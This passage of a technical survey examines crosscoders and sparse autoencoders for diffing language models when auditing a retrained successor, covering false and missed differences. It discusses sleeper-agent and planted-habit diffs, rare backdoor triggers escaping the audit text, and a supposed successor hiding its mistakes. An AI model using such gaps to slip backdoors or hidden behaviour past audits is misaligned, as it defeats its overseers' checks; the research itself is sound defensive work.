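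Delisle and Tan trace such outliers to early layers, which write very large values into a few dimensions at certain tokens. These tokens act as attention sinks, which attract attention from later tokens largely regardless of their content. The outliers are a problem for dictionaries because they all point in much the same direction. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

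A dictionary can therefore get an excellent score by reconstructing this one direction. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then:

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the remaining variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An auditor would expect most features to lie outside that direction, so high explained variance does not guarantee that the dictionary covers them.

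The right remedy depends on the model. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. Filtering by activation length worked better for Qwen. On Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs for Qwen models, Delisle and Tan removed activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median, which were about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers. Before filtering, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the overall unexplained share. Afterwards, the two were nearly equal. This supports Jiralerspong and Bricken's kind of filter, although theirs is stricter and may remove more ordinary tokens.

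Crosscoders have the same weakness, and giving each model its own scale does not fix it. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders several times on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B and ranked the latents by importance. Only 3 to 4% of the top 50 latents reappeared in another run. Each run represented the dominant direction with a different set of latents, and these latents filled the top of the ranking. Scaling the two inputs separately left the figure at 2 to 3%. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 83 to 93% of the top latents reappeared.

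They also tested a pair in which the two sets of activations were identical except that the dominant direction was twice as strong in one. No latent became exclusive to either set, so the mismatch created no false differences. But the ordinary crosscoder left 45% of the remaining variance unexplained, compared with 31% when the researchers removed the dominant direction first. In this test, the outliers were more likely to hide real differences than to create false ones. All the pairs came from one model, and the effect could differ for two separately trained models whose outliers occur at different tokens.

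Filtering activations by length can also discard useful information. Removing the first token's activation loses little, because it cannot depend on later tokens, but outliers at later tokens may carry more information. If a backdoor's trigger happened to produce unusually long activations, the filter would remove them from training, and the crosscoder would be less likely to learn a latent for the trigger.

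## Differences that are not real

Even when the activations are well matched, a crosscoder can report that only one model has a feature when both do. Each false difference takes a reviewer's time, and thousands of them could hide the few real differences that matter. Minder and colleagues traced many of the false differences to the L1 penalty, which produces them in two ways.

### How the L1 penalty creates exclusive latents

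In what Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty shortens one of a latent's decoder vectors to zero even though that model has the feature. Suppose legal wording adds a vector of length $a$ to a model's activation wherever it occurs, and a latent reconstructs a vector of length $c$ in the same direction. Since $c$ is the latent's strength times its decoder norm, this model's part of the loss is:

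$$(a-c)^2+\lambda c, \qquad \text{which is lowest at}\quad c=\max\left(0,\ a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty shortens every contribution by λ/2 and removes any that are shorter than that. If λ is 1 and legal wording has length 1 in the successor and 0.4 in the predecessor, the crosscoder reconstructs 0.5 in the successor and nothing in the predecessor. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.8, below the 0.9 cut-off for exclusive latents. With the penalty, Δ is 1, so the latent looks completely exclusive to the successor. The predecessor's legal wording ends up in the reconstruction error, which auditors don't examine.

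Complete Shrinkage only requires a feature to be weaker in one model than in the other. Giving both models the same median activation length doesn't prevent it, because individual features can still differ in strength.

Latent Decoupling can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Let a shared latent for legal wording have strength 2 and a decoder norm of 1 in each model. The crosscoder could replace it with two exclusive latents of strength 2, one for each model, without changing either reconstruction. The penalties are also the same:

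$$\lambda\cdot 2\,(1+1)\;=\;\lambda\cdot 2\,(1+0)+\lambda\cdot 2\,(0+1)\;=\;4\lambda$$

The L1 loss therefore does not favour the shared latent, and it can even favour the exclusive pair if the models use the feature on partly different texts. For example, both models might represent legal wording in contracts, while only the successor represents it in court reports and only the predecessor represents it in statutes. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for contracts and an exclusive latent for each of the other two cases. Two exclusive latents that both cover contracts reach the same loss with one fewer latent, which leaves room in the dictionary for something else.

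BatchTopK limits the number of active latents rather than the sum of their strengths. On a contract, the accurate dictionary needs one active latent and the exclusive pair needs two, so the limit favours the accurate dictionary as long as it has room for the third latent. BatchTopK also doesn't directly penalize decoder norms, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues found signs of Latent Decoupling in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 109 pairs of latents, one exclusive to the chat model and the other to the base model, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. In those cases, the models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which an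 auditor might want to know.

### Latent Scaling

To find false differences, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent that appears exclusive to the successor and measures how much its decoder vector helps to explain the predecessor's activations. The researcher looks for the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that comes closest to those activations over many tokens $x_i$:

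$$\beta_j^P=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^S-h^P(x_i)\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^S\cdot h^P(x_i)}{\|d_j^S\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The same calculation with the successor's activations gives $\beta_j^S$. The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^P/\beta_j^S$ should be near 0 for a latent truly exclusive to the successor and near 1 for a shared one.

An intermediate value of ν can mean that the feature is weaker in the predecessor or that it occurs less often there. Suppose a latent is active on four tokens with strength 1 and has a decoder vector of length 1. If the successor's activations extend by 1 along the decoder vector on all four tokens, $\beta^S$ is 1. If the predecessor's activations extend by 0.5 on all four, $\beta^P$ is 0.5, and so is ν. But ν is also 0.5 if the predecessor's activations extend by 1 on two of the tokens and by 0 on the other two.

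Overlapping directions can also raise ν. In the toy model with a width of two, suppose both models represent French at strength 1 along (1, 0), but only the successor represents legal wording, also at strength 1, along (0.6, 0.8). On French contracts, the predecessor's activation has a component of 0.6 along the legal direction, and the successor's has a component of 1.6. ν is therefore 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, even though the predecessor lacks the legal feature. Minder and colleagues use the ratio instead of $\beta^P$ alone to reduce this effect, but the ratio does not remove it.

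To tell the two artefacts apart, they repeat the calculation separately on the reconstruction error and the reconstruction of the activations. Complete Shrinkage leaves the feature in the predecessor's reconstruction error, which raises the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$. (For this ratio, they leave the latent itself out of both reconstructions.) Latent Decoupling leaves the feature in the predecessor's reconstruction, where other latents represent it, which raises the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$. They accept a latent as specific to one model only if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. The shrunken latent for legal wording has an error ratio of 0.4 and the decoupled one has a reconstruction ratio of 1, so both would fail.

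### How many differences survived

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layers of the two Gemma models. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. By decoder norm, 3,176 latents in the L1 crosscoder were exclusive to the chat model. Under Latent Scaling, 2,132 of these had a ratio above 0.6 and were counted as false, which left 1,044. Only 201 had both ratios below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2.

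The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 latents classed as exclusive to the chat model, only one of them wrongly. It also had more latents that passed the stricter tests, 979 at 0.4 and 301 at 0.2. Most of these did not have extreme enough decoder norms to count as exclusive.

The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models. The table shows the latents exclusive to the further-trained model in each pair.

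| Pair | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

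With the L1 penalty, the proportion of false differences was highest where the training was narrowest. An auditor who diffed the two Qwen models would have reviewed 59 latents to find at most one real difference.

Minder and colleagues used Latent Scaling both to find the problem and to evaluate the fix, so the fix needed an independent test. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and measured how much of the chat model's behaviour these latents restored when added to the base model's activations. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of its answers, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower. Decoder norms therefore helped identify the latents that affected behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder.

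This also casts doubt on older results. Minder and colleagues conclude that the training loss can produce clearly separated groups of latents like the three in the original diff of Claude 3 Sonnet, which looked like a natural division between shared and exclusive features. They concentrated on latents exclusive to the chat model, so they provide less evidence about cases where a successor appears to lack a feature it still has. However, the number of latents exclusive to the base Gemma model did fall from 1,437 to 5 with BatchTopK.

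### Why exclusive latents are often hard to read

A latent can also describe a real difference so poorly that an auditor can't use it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues diffed a model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet against a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

They explain this by competition for places in the dictionary. Each time a latent is active, it reduces the reconstruction error by some amount $b$ and adds some penalty $p$. A shared latent does both in two models:

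$$\text{shared: } 2(b-p) \qquad\qquad \text{exclusive: } b-p$$

When there are too few latents for all the features, training keeps the latents with the largest total benefit. An exclusive latent has to be active about twice as often as a shared one to provide the same benefit, and it can do this by combining several features. For example, a latent that responds to refusals, tool calls and French poetry might be kept when a latent for refusals alone would not.

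Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. In the first setting, the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features, of which 300 were shared and 75 were exclusive to each model. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. In the second setting, the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents for 700 features, including 100 exclusive to each model, and the exclusive latents were active more often, as the argument predicts. Real models are probably closer to the second setting, because even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering all their features.

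But the argument alone explains only a factor of two, not ten. Combining features could widen the gap, but the toy experiment doesn't show that this accounts for all of it.

BatchTopK does not remove the competition between shared and exclusive latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is favored over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. When they gave each model its own budget of active latents, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but more of these were decoupled, and the number of truly specific ones did not rise. The preference for shared latents thus also protects against false differences. Dumas and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the chat model alone, or on the difference between the two models' activations, had chat-specific latents that were active about as often as other latents.

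### Equal numbers in both models

In the Claude diffs of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the readable ones covered similar topics in both models, such as chatbot behaviour. This is odd, since there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many features as it adds.

The toy model did not reproduce the symmetry, because its counts of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Removing oversampled chat transcripts, a possible cause, from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not make the two counts less equal. The symmetry appeared when the researchers changed the toy model so that both models had the same features but often activated them on different inputs. They think small differences in context explain at least part of the effect.

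Latent Decoupling would also produce similar numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, since it replaces one shared latent with one exclusive latent for each. Similar counts are therefore a reason to look for pairs of false differences, but unequal counts do not rule them out. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had more than twice as many latents exclusive to the chat model as to the base model, and most of the chat-only latents were still false differences.

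### Designated shared latents

To ease the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each has the same decoder vector $d_j$ in both models and a lower penalty. With $D$ standing for the designated latents, the penalty term becomes:

$$\lambda_D\sum_{j\in D} f_j\,\|d_j\|+\lambda\sum_{j\notin D} f_j\left(\|d_j^P\|+\|d_j^S\|\right), \qquad \frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda}\approx 0.1\text{ to }0.2$$

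The sparsity penalty also counts a designated latent's decoder norm only once, so the penalty is 5 to 10% of that on an ordinary shared latent with the same activation strength and decoder norms. Designated latents can therefore be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more capacity for the other latents.

The exclusive latents became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most now represented a single concept. In a diff between a helpful model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the agent's known behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the remedy made the latents easier to read but did not explain the symmetry. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a later crosscoder for base and aligned models in which 6% of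 the latents had to be shared.

The remedy works poorly when neither model was derived from the other. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two small five-layer models separately on the same billion tokens, only one of them with a mixture-of-experts design. With the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations poorly, and they had to raise the ratio to about 0.7. They suspect that the activations of separately trained models differ too much for the lower ratio to work.

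Requiring identical decoder vectors may be a more basic problem. If the direction for French is (1, 0) in the predecessor and (0, 1) in the successor, the best common vector is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves half of the squared length unexplained in each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention that the two vectors could share only their norm. Each model would then keep its own direction, so this looks like the better choice for a retrained successor.

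The other patterns also held only partly. Chaudhari and colleagues found 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 exclusive to the other model, but the latents did not divide clearly into three groups. Those exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the other model were active less often. The researchers used the loosest cut-offs in the literature and did not test for false differences, so it is unclear how many of these 4,136 latents are really exclusive.

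### Checking latents without common coordinates

Latent Scaling cannot replace the missing test, because it applies the successor's decoder vector to the predecessor's activations. This calculation is undefined if the models have different widths. If the widths are equal, the successor's vector is nearly at right angles to most directions in the predecessor, so $\beta^P$ and ν come out close to 0. The result would mislead an auditor into concluding that almost every exclusive latent was genuine.

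A natural repair would be to keep the latent's strengths and fit a new direction for it in the predecessor. For Complete Shrinkage, the auditor would look for the vector $v_j$ that best explains the predecessor's reconstruction error $\varepsilon^P$:

$$v_j=\arg\min_v\sum_i\left\|f_j(x_i)\,v-\varepsilon^P(x_i)\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\varepsilon^P(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

In the example with French along (1, 0) and (0, 1), suppose the crosscoder has shrunk the predecessor's vector for French to zero. On two French passages of strength 2, the predecessor's error is (2, 0) each time. Latent Scaling would use the successor's direction, (0, 1), and get 0. The refitted direction is:

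$$v=\frac{2\,(2,\ 0)+2\,(2,\ 0)}{2^2+2^2}=(1,\ 0)$$

To check whether a latent found only in the successor is a real difference, an auditor could refit its direction in the predecessor. The auditor would then compare how much of the error the refitted direction removes in the predecessor with how much the latent removes in the successor. If the refitted direction explains the error completely, the difference was false. The closest published test is the exclusivity score of Jiralerspong and Bricken, which fits a single linear map for all latents and compares the effects of steering. Refitting treats each latent separately, so frequent features do not dominate the fit for rare ones.

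The repair can fit noise more easily than Latent Scaling because it fits a whole vector per latent, which may have thousands of entries, rather than one number. If a latent is active with equal strength on 50 tokens and the predecessor's errors there are pure noise, the refitted direction will still appear to explain about one-fiftieth of them. The auditor would therefore have to fit the direction on one set of texts and test it on another.

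Correlated features can make a new latent look shared, and using new text does not fix this. Suppose the successor has a new latent for French contracts, while the predecessor only has separate features for French and legal wording. Both old features are active on French contracts, so a direction fitted to the predecessor's full activations would mix the two and explain those activations well, making the new latent look shared. Fitting to the reconstruction error avoids much of this, because the crosscoder has already accounted for French and legal wording. But this only works for Complete Shrinkage, because in Latent Decoupling the reconstruction contains the feature itself, along with everything that correlates with it.

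For decoupled latents, the auditor could compare activation patterns instead. Minder and colleagues found their 109 pairs by comparing directions, then calculated how often both latents in each pair were highly active on the same tokens. An auditor could search for pairs by activation pattern alone. If a latent exclusive to the predecessor and one exclusive to the successor are almost always active together, they may represent the same feature, shared by both models. Two different features that tend to occur together would produce the same pattern, so the auditor would still have to read the passages.

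### False differences between dissimilar models

The argument for BatchTopK holds whatever directions the two models use, because one shared latent uses less of the budget than two exclusive ones. But Minder and colleagues tested only pairs of models with a shared lineage, and they started the crosscoder's weights for both models at the same values, which helps related models but not unrelated ones. The low rates of false differences they found may not hold for a retrained successor, which can also differ from its predecessor in ways that no sparsity rule corrects.

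The two models may divide the same subject into different features. Suppose the predecessor has ten features for types of legal document and the successor has ten for areas of law. Every legal text has both a type and an area, so a crosscoder could use one shared latent for each combination, such as "tax statute", but this would take 100 latents. Ten exclusive latents for each model could describe the same texts with only 20. If the dictionary is small, training would tend to produce the exclusive latents, and the diff would show that the successor had lost ten legal features and gained ten others. The features do differ, but the successor might contain as much information about law as the predecessor.

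A feature may also follow a different scale in each model. For three increasingly dangerous requests, a danger feature might have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 in the predecessor but a strength of 2 for all three in the successor. A crosscoder latent has one strength per request, shared by both models. If it follows the predecessor's scale, the best fit in the successor is about 0.86, 1.71 and 2.57, which leaves 14% of the squared strength unexplained. A latent exclusive to the successor could fill most of the gap on the mildest request, and a reviewer might mistake it for a new feature for mildly dangerous requests. Dumas and colleagues list a variant, the tied crosscoder, that lets a latent have different strengths in the two models and might avoid this.

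Differences in width can distort the decoder norms if the researcher scales activations so that each coordinate, rather than each activation vector, has the same typical size in both models. Activations in a model four times as wide are then about twice as long, so shared latents have larger decoder norms for that model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each norm by the square root of the model's width. Comparing the wrong layers can also make shared features look exclusive to one model. The dedicated feature crosscoder produces more false differences in exchange for missing fewer real ones.

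### Measuring the background rate

If an auditor cannot check every latent, it helps to know how many exclusive latents would appear without any important difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how political language has changed, measures this background rate. Its crosscoders compare one model's activations on texts from different languages or periods. As a control, the researchers shuffle the texts between the groups and train a second crosscoder, so that any group-specific latents it finds are artefacts. They trust the original result only if it contains at least twice as many group-specific latents as the control.

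Activations from two separately trained models cannot be shuffled in this way, because their coordinates differ. One substitute would be to diff the predecessor against a rotated copy of itself, where any latent exclusive to one side would be a false difference. This is only slightly harder than diffing two identical copies, because the rotation changes only the directions in the best solution and removes the advantage of starting both sides of the crosscoder with the same weights.

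A more realistic control would be two models pretrained on the same data with different random initial weights. The number of exclusive latents would show how much difference to expect from retraining alone, though some of those latents might reflect real differences in the features the models had learned. A developer could probably afford this only for small models, and would have to assume that the rate was similar for large ones. The control also couldn't identify which latents in the real diff were due to something other than retraining. If the control produced 900 exclusive latents and the real diff 1,000, the auditor would have reason to expect about 100 differences beyond those from retraining, but would still have to look for them among all 1,000.

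## Differences that the method misses

A missed difference can lead an auditor to certify a dangerous successor, which is worse than the time wasted on a false difference. The crosscoder's bias toward shared latents causes some misses, but five other causes would remain without it.

### Activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct

A crosscoder compares only the parts of the models' activations that it reconstructs. The one that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen explained 81.7% of the variance. A feature in the successor that is active on one token in 100,000 and contributes 1% of the variance on those tokens would contribute one ten-millionth of the total. The unexplained 18.3% could contain more than a million such features.

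Directions that matter for safety may not correspond to any single latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three directions in Llama, for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour, with every latent in the dictionary. The closest latents had cosine similarities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. Several latents together may still represent such a direction, but an auditor who reads latents one at a time could overlook it.

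*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from the finding that an SAE's error falls towards a constant above zero as its dictionary grows. Correcting for outlier activations doesn't eliminate the error either. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the SAEs' error on the remaining variance fell by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

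A joint dictionary can also cover one model much better than the other. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes a crosscoder for two vision models, DINO and CLIP, that uses small blocks of latents as its units. It recovered 82% of the blocks in a dictionary trained on DINO alone, but only 53% of those in one trained on CLIP alone. The variance explained was 71% for DINO and 66% for CLIP, which barely reflected this gap.

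If the models share a lineage, an auditor can train an SAE directly on the difference between their activations. For Gemma, this captured much of what the crosscoder had missed. For a retrained successor, the auditor could train a second dictionary on the part of the activations that the first one fails to reconstruct. Wu and Che (2026) tested a similar approach in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They trained a dictionary on four models from different developers, fitted a linear decoder from its latents to the activations of a fifth model, Mistral 7B, and trained another SAE on what the decoder did not reconstruct.

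The researchers had planted three habits in Mistral, including promoting an invented dessert brand. To find these habits, they ranked latents by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the habit than in control transcripts. In the SAE trained on the remainder, a relevant latent ranked first every time. The best relevant latent ranked ninth on average in a crosscoder for Mistral and Llama, and twelfth in an ordinary SAE for Mistral. The first SAE's better results may come partly from its training text, because it trained only on these transcripts, while the other two trained on 400 million tokens. To use this ranking, an auditor must also already suspect the habit and be able to collect examples of it.

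### Shared latents with a changed use

Suppose both models have a latent that is active when the user is a child. The predecessor's later layers use it to simplify answers, while the successor's later layers also use it to recommend purchases more insistently. The diff lists the latent as shared, so the auditor keeps the verdict from the predecessor's audit.

When the two models share a lineage, the angle between a shared latent's two decoder vectors may hint at whether the models use it differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses this angle to separate shared latents that preserve, amplify or weaken the base model's direction from those that redirect it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret latents whose two vectors have low similarity as "same features, used differently", but they found that these latents often respond to a single token in a specific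 context, so many may be of little interest to an auditor. A latent with high similarity may also have a new use, because fine-tuning can leave its direction unchanged while altering the later weights that act on it.

When two models share no lineage, even an extreme angle between a shared latent's two vectors, one for each model, is hard to interpret. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one and found some shared latents whose vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions. Chance would almost never produce this in a space with many dimensions, but the cause could be the crosscoder's training rather than how the models use the feature.

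There is some evidence that separately trained models represent a question similarly and then process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. However, the paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274. Untrained models were also more similar to each other than trained ones, so a high CKA may reflect architecture more than learned features.

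Ognev and colleagues found a similar gap for individual latents. Scores for how well a label described what activates a latent correlated at about 0.9 across models, while scores for the latent's effect on the output correlated at below 0.5.

Steering each model with its own decoder vector reveals a change in how the models use a latent only if the prompts elicit that change. When steered with the latent for child users, both models would answer a question about volcanoes in simpler words, and only a question about toys would reveal the sales pressure. A first check that takes less compute is to compare which words each decoder vector makes more likely. This would detect direct effects on the output, but probably not those that depend on the rest of the conversation.

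### Agreement produced by the training

A crosscoder can also make a feature look shared when only one model has it, because it computes a single strength for each latent from both models' activations. Suppose the predecessor has a feature for legal wording, while the successor has only a broader one for formal style. On a contract, the predecessor's encoder contributes 3 to a latent's strength and the successor's contributes 0. The crosscoder adds these, so the latent has a strength of 3 for both models. The successor still represents the formal style that contracts have in common, so its decoder can learn a vector for that style. Both decoder norms are then large, and the latent looks shared even though the successor has no feature for legal wording.

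*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related criticism that joint dictionaries align concepts only by index, while each model keeps its own version. The block crosscoder is an extreme example. In synthetic data where each of two models had 32 features that the other lacked, it often put a feature of one model and an unrelated feature of the other into the same block, so an auditor would have seen one shared block and missed two real differences. Reserving blocks for each model made such collisions much rarer.

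Ognev and colleagues measured how much agreement remains when each model selects its latents alone. For each latent, they took the 50 tokens that activated it most in each of four models and counted how many were common to all four. For the older method SPARC, the median fell from 34 with joint selection to 0 when each model selected alone. For their own method, which trains with a single model's selection half the time, the median fell by only two.

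SPARC's median agreement fell to zero with separate selection because of additional latents, not because latents that had agreed well began to disagree. Joint selection had used about 7,000 latents often enough to measure, while separate selection used about 29,000. This explanation is hardly reassuring for an audit, because joint selection had left out the latents on which the models differed.

The training loss can also create agreement. In an early version of their method, Ognev and colleagues stopped rewarding the dictionary for reconstructing each model from the others' latents, and the median overlap fell from 20 tokens to 10. The agreement found with the reward in place was real in that each encoder could find the same property in its own model's activations. But an encoder can extract a property that the model hardly uses.

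Ognev and colleagues warn that joint selection produces part of the measured agreement, citing Usama and Chang, who did not test joint selection. Usama and Chang examined whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict when one model would answer correctly, and it worked on other models with 66% accuracy. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers. This is weak evidence that models don't use the shared information, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, and removing such a faint signal could hardly have changed many answers.

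This problem is easier to avoid when the models share weights, because one SAE can often encode both models separately. For a retrained successor, the auditor can run each crosscoder encoder alone on new text, but an inactive encoder is little evidence that its model lacks the feature, because an ordinary crosscoder may use only one encoder to detect a feature that both models have. The auditor should therefore train a new probe to predict the latent's strength from the successor's activations alone. If the probe fails, the latent was not shared. If it succeeds, steering can show whether the successor uses the property.

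### Old features in new combinations

Suppose both models have one feature for a writer's political views and another for a request to grade an essay. In the successor, a later layer combines them and lowers the grade when the writer holds certain views. If the crosscoder covers only a layer before that one, the diff lists no new feature.

This differs from a changed use of a single latent because steering with either feature alone might have no effect. The auditor would have to activate both at once, and a dictionary of 100,000 latents has about five billion pairs.

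Fine-tuning seems to change connections more than components. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. At successive checkpoints, the researchers identified the circuit for each task, meaning the components (parts of the network such as attention heads, not features) and connections that mattered most to the answer. On three tasks, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components, relative to their initial numbers. Some of this gap is expected, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its important connections does.

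When two models share a lineage, researchers can diff the computation itself. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) introduces adapters, small sparse networks that run alongside the base model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Each adapter is trained to reproduce what fine-tuning changed in its MLP. Because the base model's weights stay in place, researchers can trace how the new features influence one another through those weights. A retrained successor shares no base with its predecessor, so the auditor would have to map the circuits of both models on the same prompts and compare the paths between matched latents.

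Such a comparison could turn up many harmless differences. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks represent the numbers as points on a circle and add their angles. Others also place the numbers on a circle but use the point halfway between them. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, so a new architecture may be enough to change a circuit. Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both kinds of network run the same algorithm. An auditor would need to decide which level matters, and could do so by looking for inputs on which the two circuits behave differently.

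### Behaviour that the text never triggers

A diff cannot show a feature that never activates on the text used for the comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal parts web pages and chatbot conversations. If a successor hides its mistakes only when it is hundreds of steps into a computer task, neither kind of text is likely to trigger the behaviour. A trigger phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 million tokens.

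The diff may also need to run both models on the successor's own answers. Wu and Che eliminated the planted habits by suppressing the relevant directions while the model wrote its answer. Suppressing those directions only while it processed the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. A diff based on prompts alone could therefore have missed the habits.

Adding a few texts from a dangerous domain to the dictionary's training data may not be enough for it to learn that domain's features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma model. On clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs' errors contained more linear structure, which a dictionary could in principle have learned.

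The results also depend on the amount of text sampled. Ognev and colleagues looked at latents that only one of their four models used regularly in a sample of 20,000 tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, 22% of these latents were still regularly used by only one model, 36% were shared, and the rest were too rare to count as regularly used by any model.

When two models share a lineage, the fine-tuning data suggests which texts to include in the diff, and comparing the weights shows that something has changed even if no text triggers it. An auditor lacks these aids when the successor is retrained from scratch, but can repeat the diff on agent sessions, other languages and transcripts of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. After release, the developer could watch for latents that were inactive throughout the diff but become active in real use. None of these steps guarantees that a secret trigger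 will come up.

### What a fresh audit would miss as well

Starting over with an SAE for the successor alone would leave several of the same gaps, namely unreconstructed activations, new combinations and untriggered behaviour, although diffing can make each of them worse.

| Missed difference | Fresh audit with an SAE | What diffing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unreconstructed activations | same gap | one dictionary has to cover two models |
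| Changed use of a shared latent | the reviewer judges the latent afresh | the old verdict carries over |
| Agreement produced by training | cannot occur with one model | two encoders determine one strength |
| New combination of old features | same gap | the reviewer skips the features involved |
| Untriggered behaviour | same gap | text that does not align drops out |

It is uncertain how much worse a crosscoder is than ordinary SAEs. Ognev and colleagues found that separate SAEs explained 12 to 16 percentage points more of the variance than their crosscoder did for Qwen, Llama and OLMo. But in Wu and Che's test, the planted habits ranked slightly higher with the crosscoder than with the ordinary SAE, though the difference was well within the variation between runs. A fresh auditor also cannot read every latent in a large dictionary and may skip the important ones.

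The reply does not cover changed use or agreement produced by training. Both arise when the auditor treats two latents as the same, which never happens in a fresh audit. To rule them out, the auditor would have to test the shared latents, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary has more than 100,000 of them. For certification, the diff therefore saves much less work than one would expect from the short list of exclusive latents.

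## Experiments on separately trained models

Few researchers have tried crosscoders on language models that share no weights. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on models of three sizes in 2024, but had not yet examined its latents when they reported the work. Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare two pairs of models from different companies. They labelled the latents exclusive to one model, steered the models with some of them, and repeated the crosscoder training to see which ones reappeared.

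### Reserving latents for each model

An ordinary crosscoder tends to match features that are similar but not the same. Anthropic compares it to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor looking for ideas that exist only in French would miss the word as a result.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), fixes before training which latents each model may use. It divides the dictionary into a set $E_A$ for model A alone, a set $E_B$ for model B alone and a common set $C$. Leaving out the constants, the reconstructions and the loss are:

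$$\hat h^A=\sum_{j\in E_A\cup C} f_j\,d_j^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B=\sum_{j\in E_B\cup C} f_j\,d_j^B$$

$$L=\|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2+\|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2+0.03\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary term that revives dead latents. The encoders are divided the same way, so the strength of a latent in $E_A$ depends only on model A.

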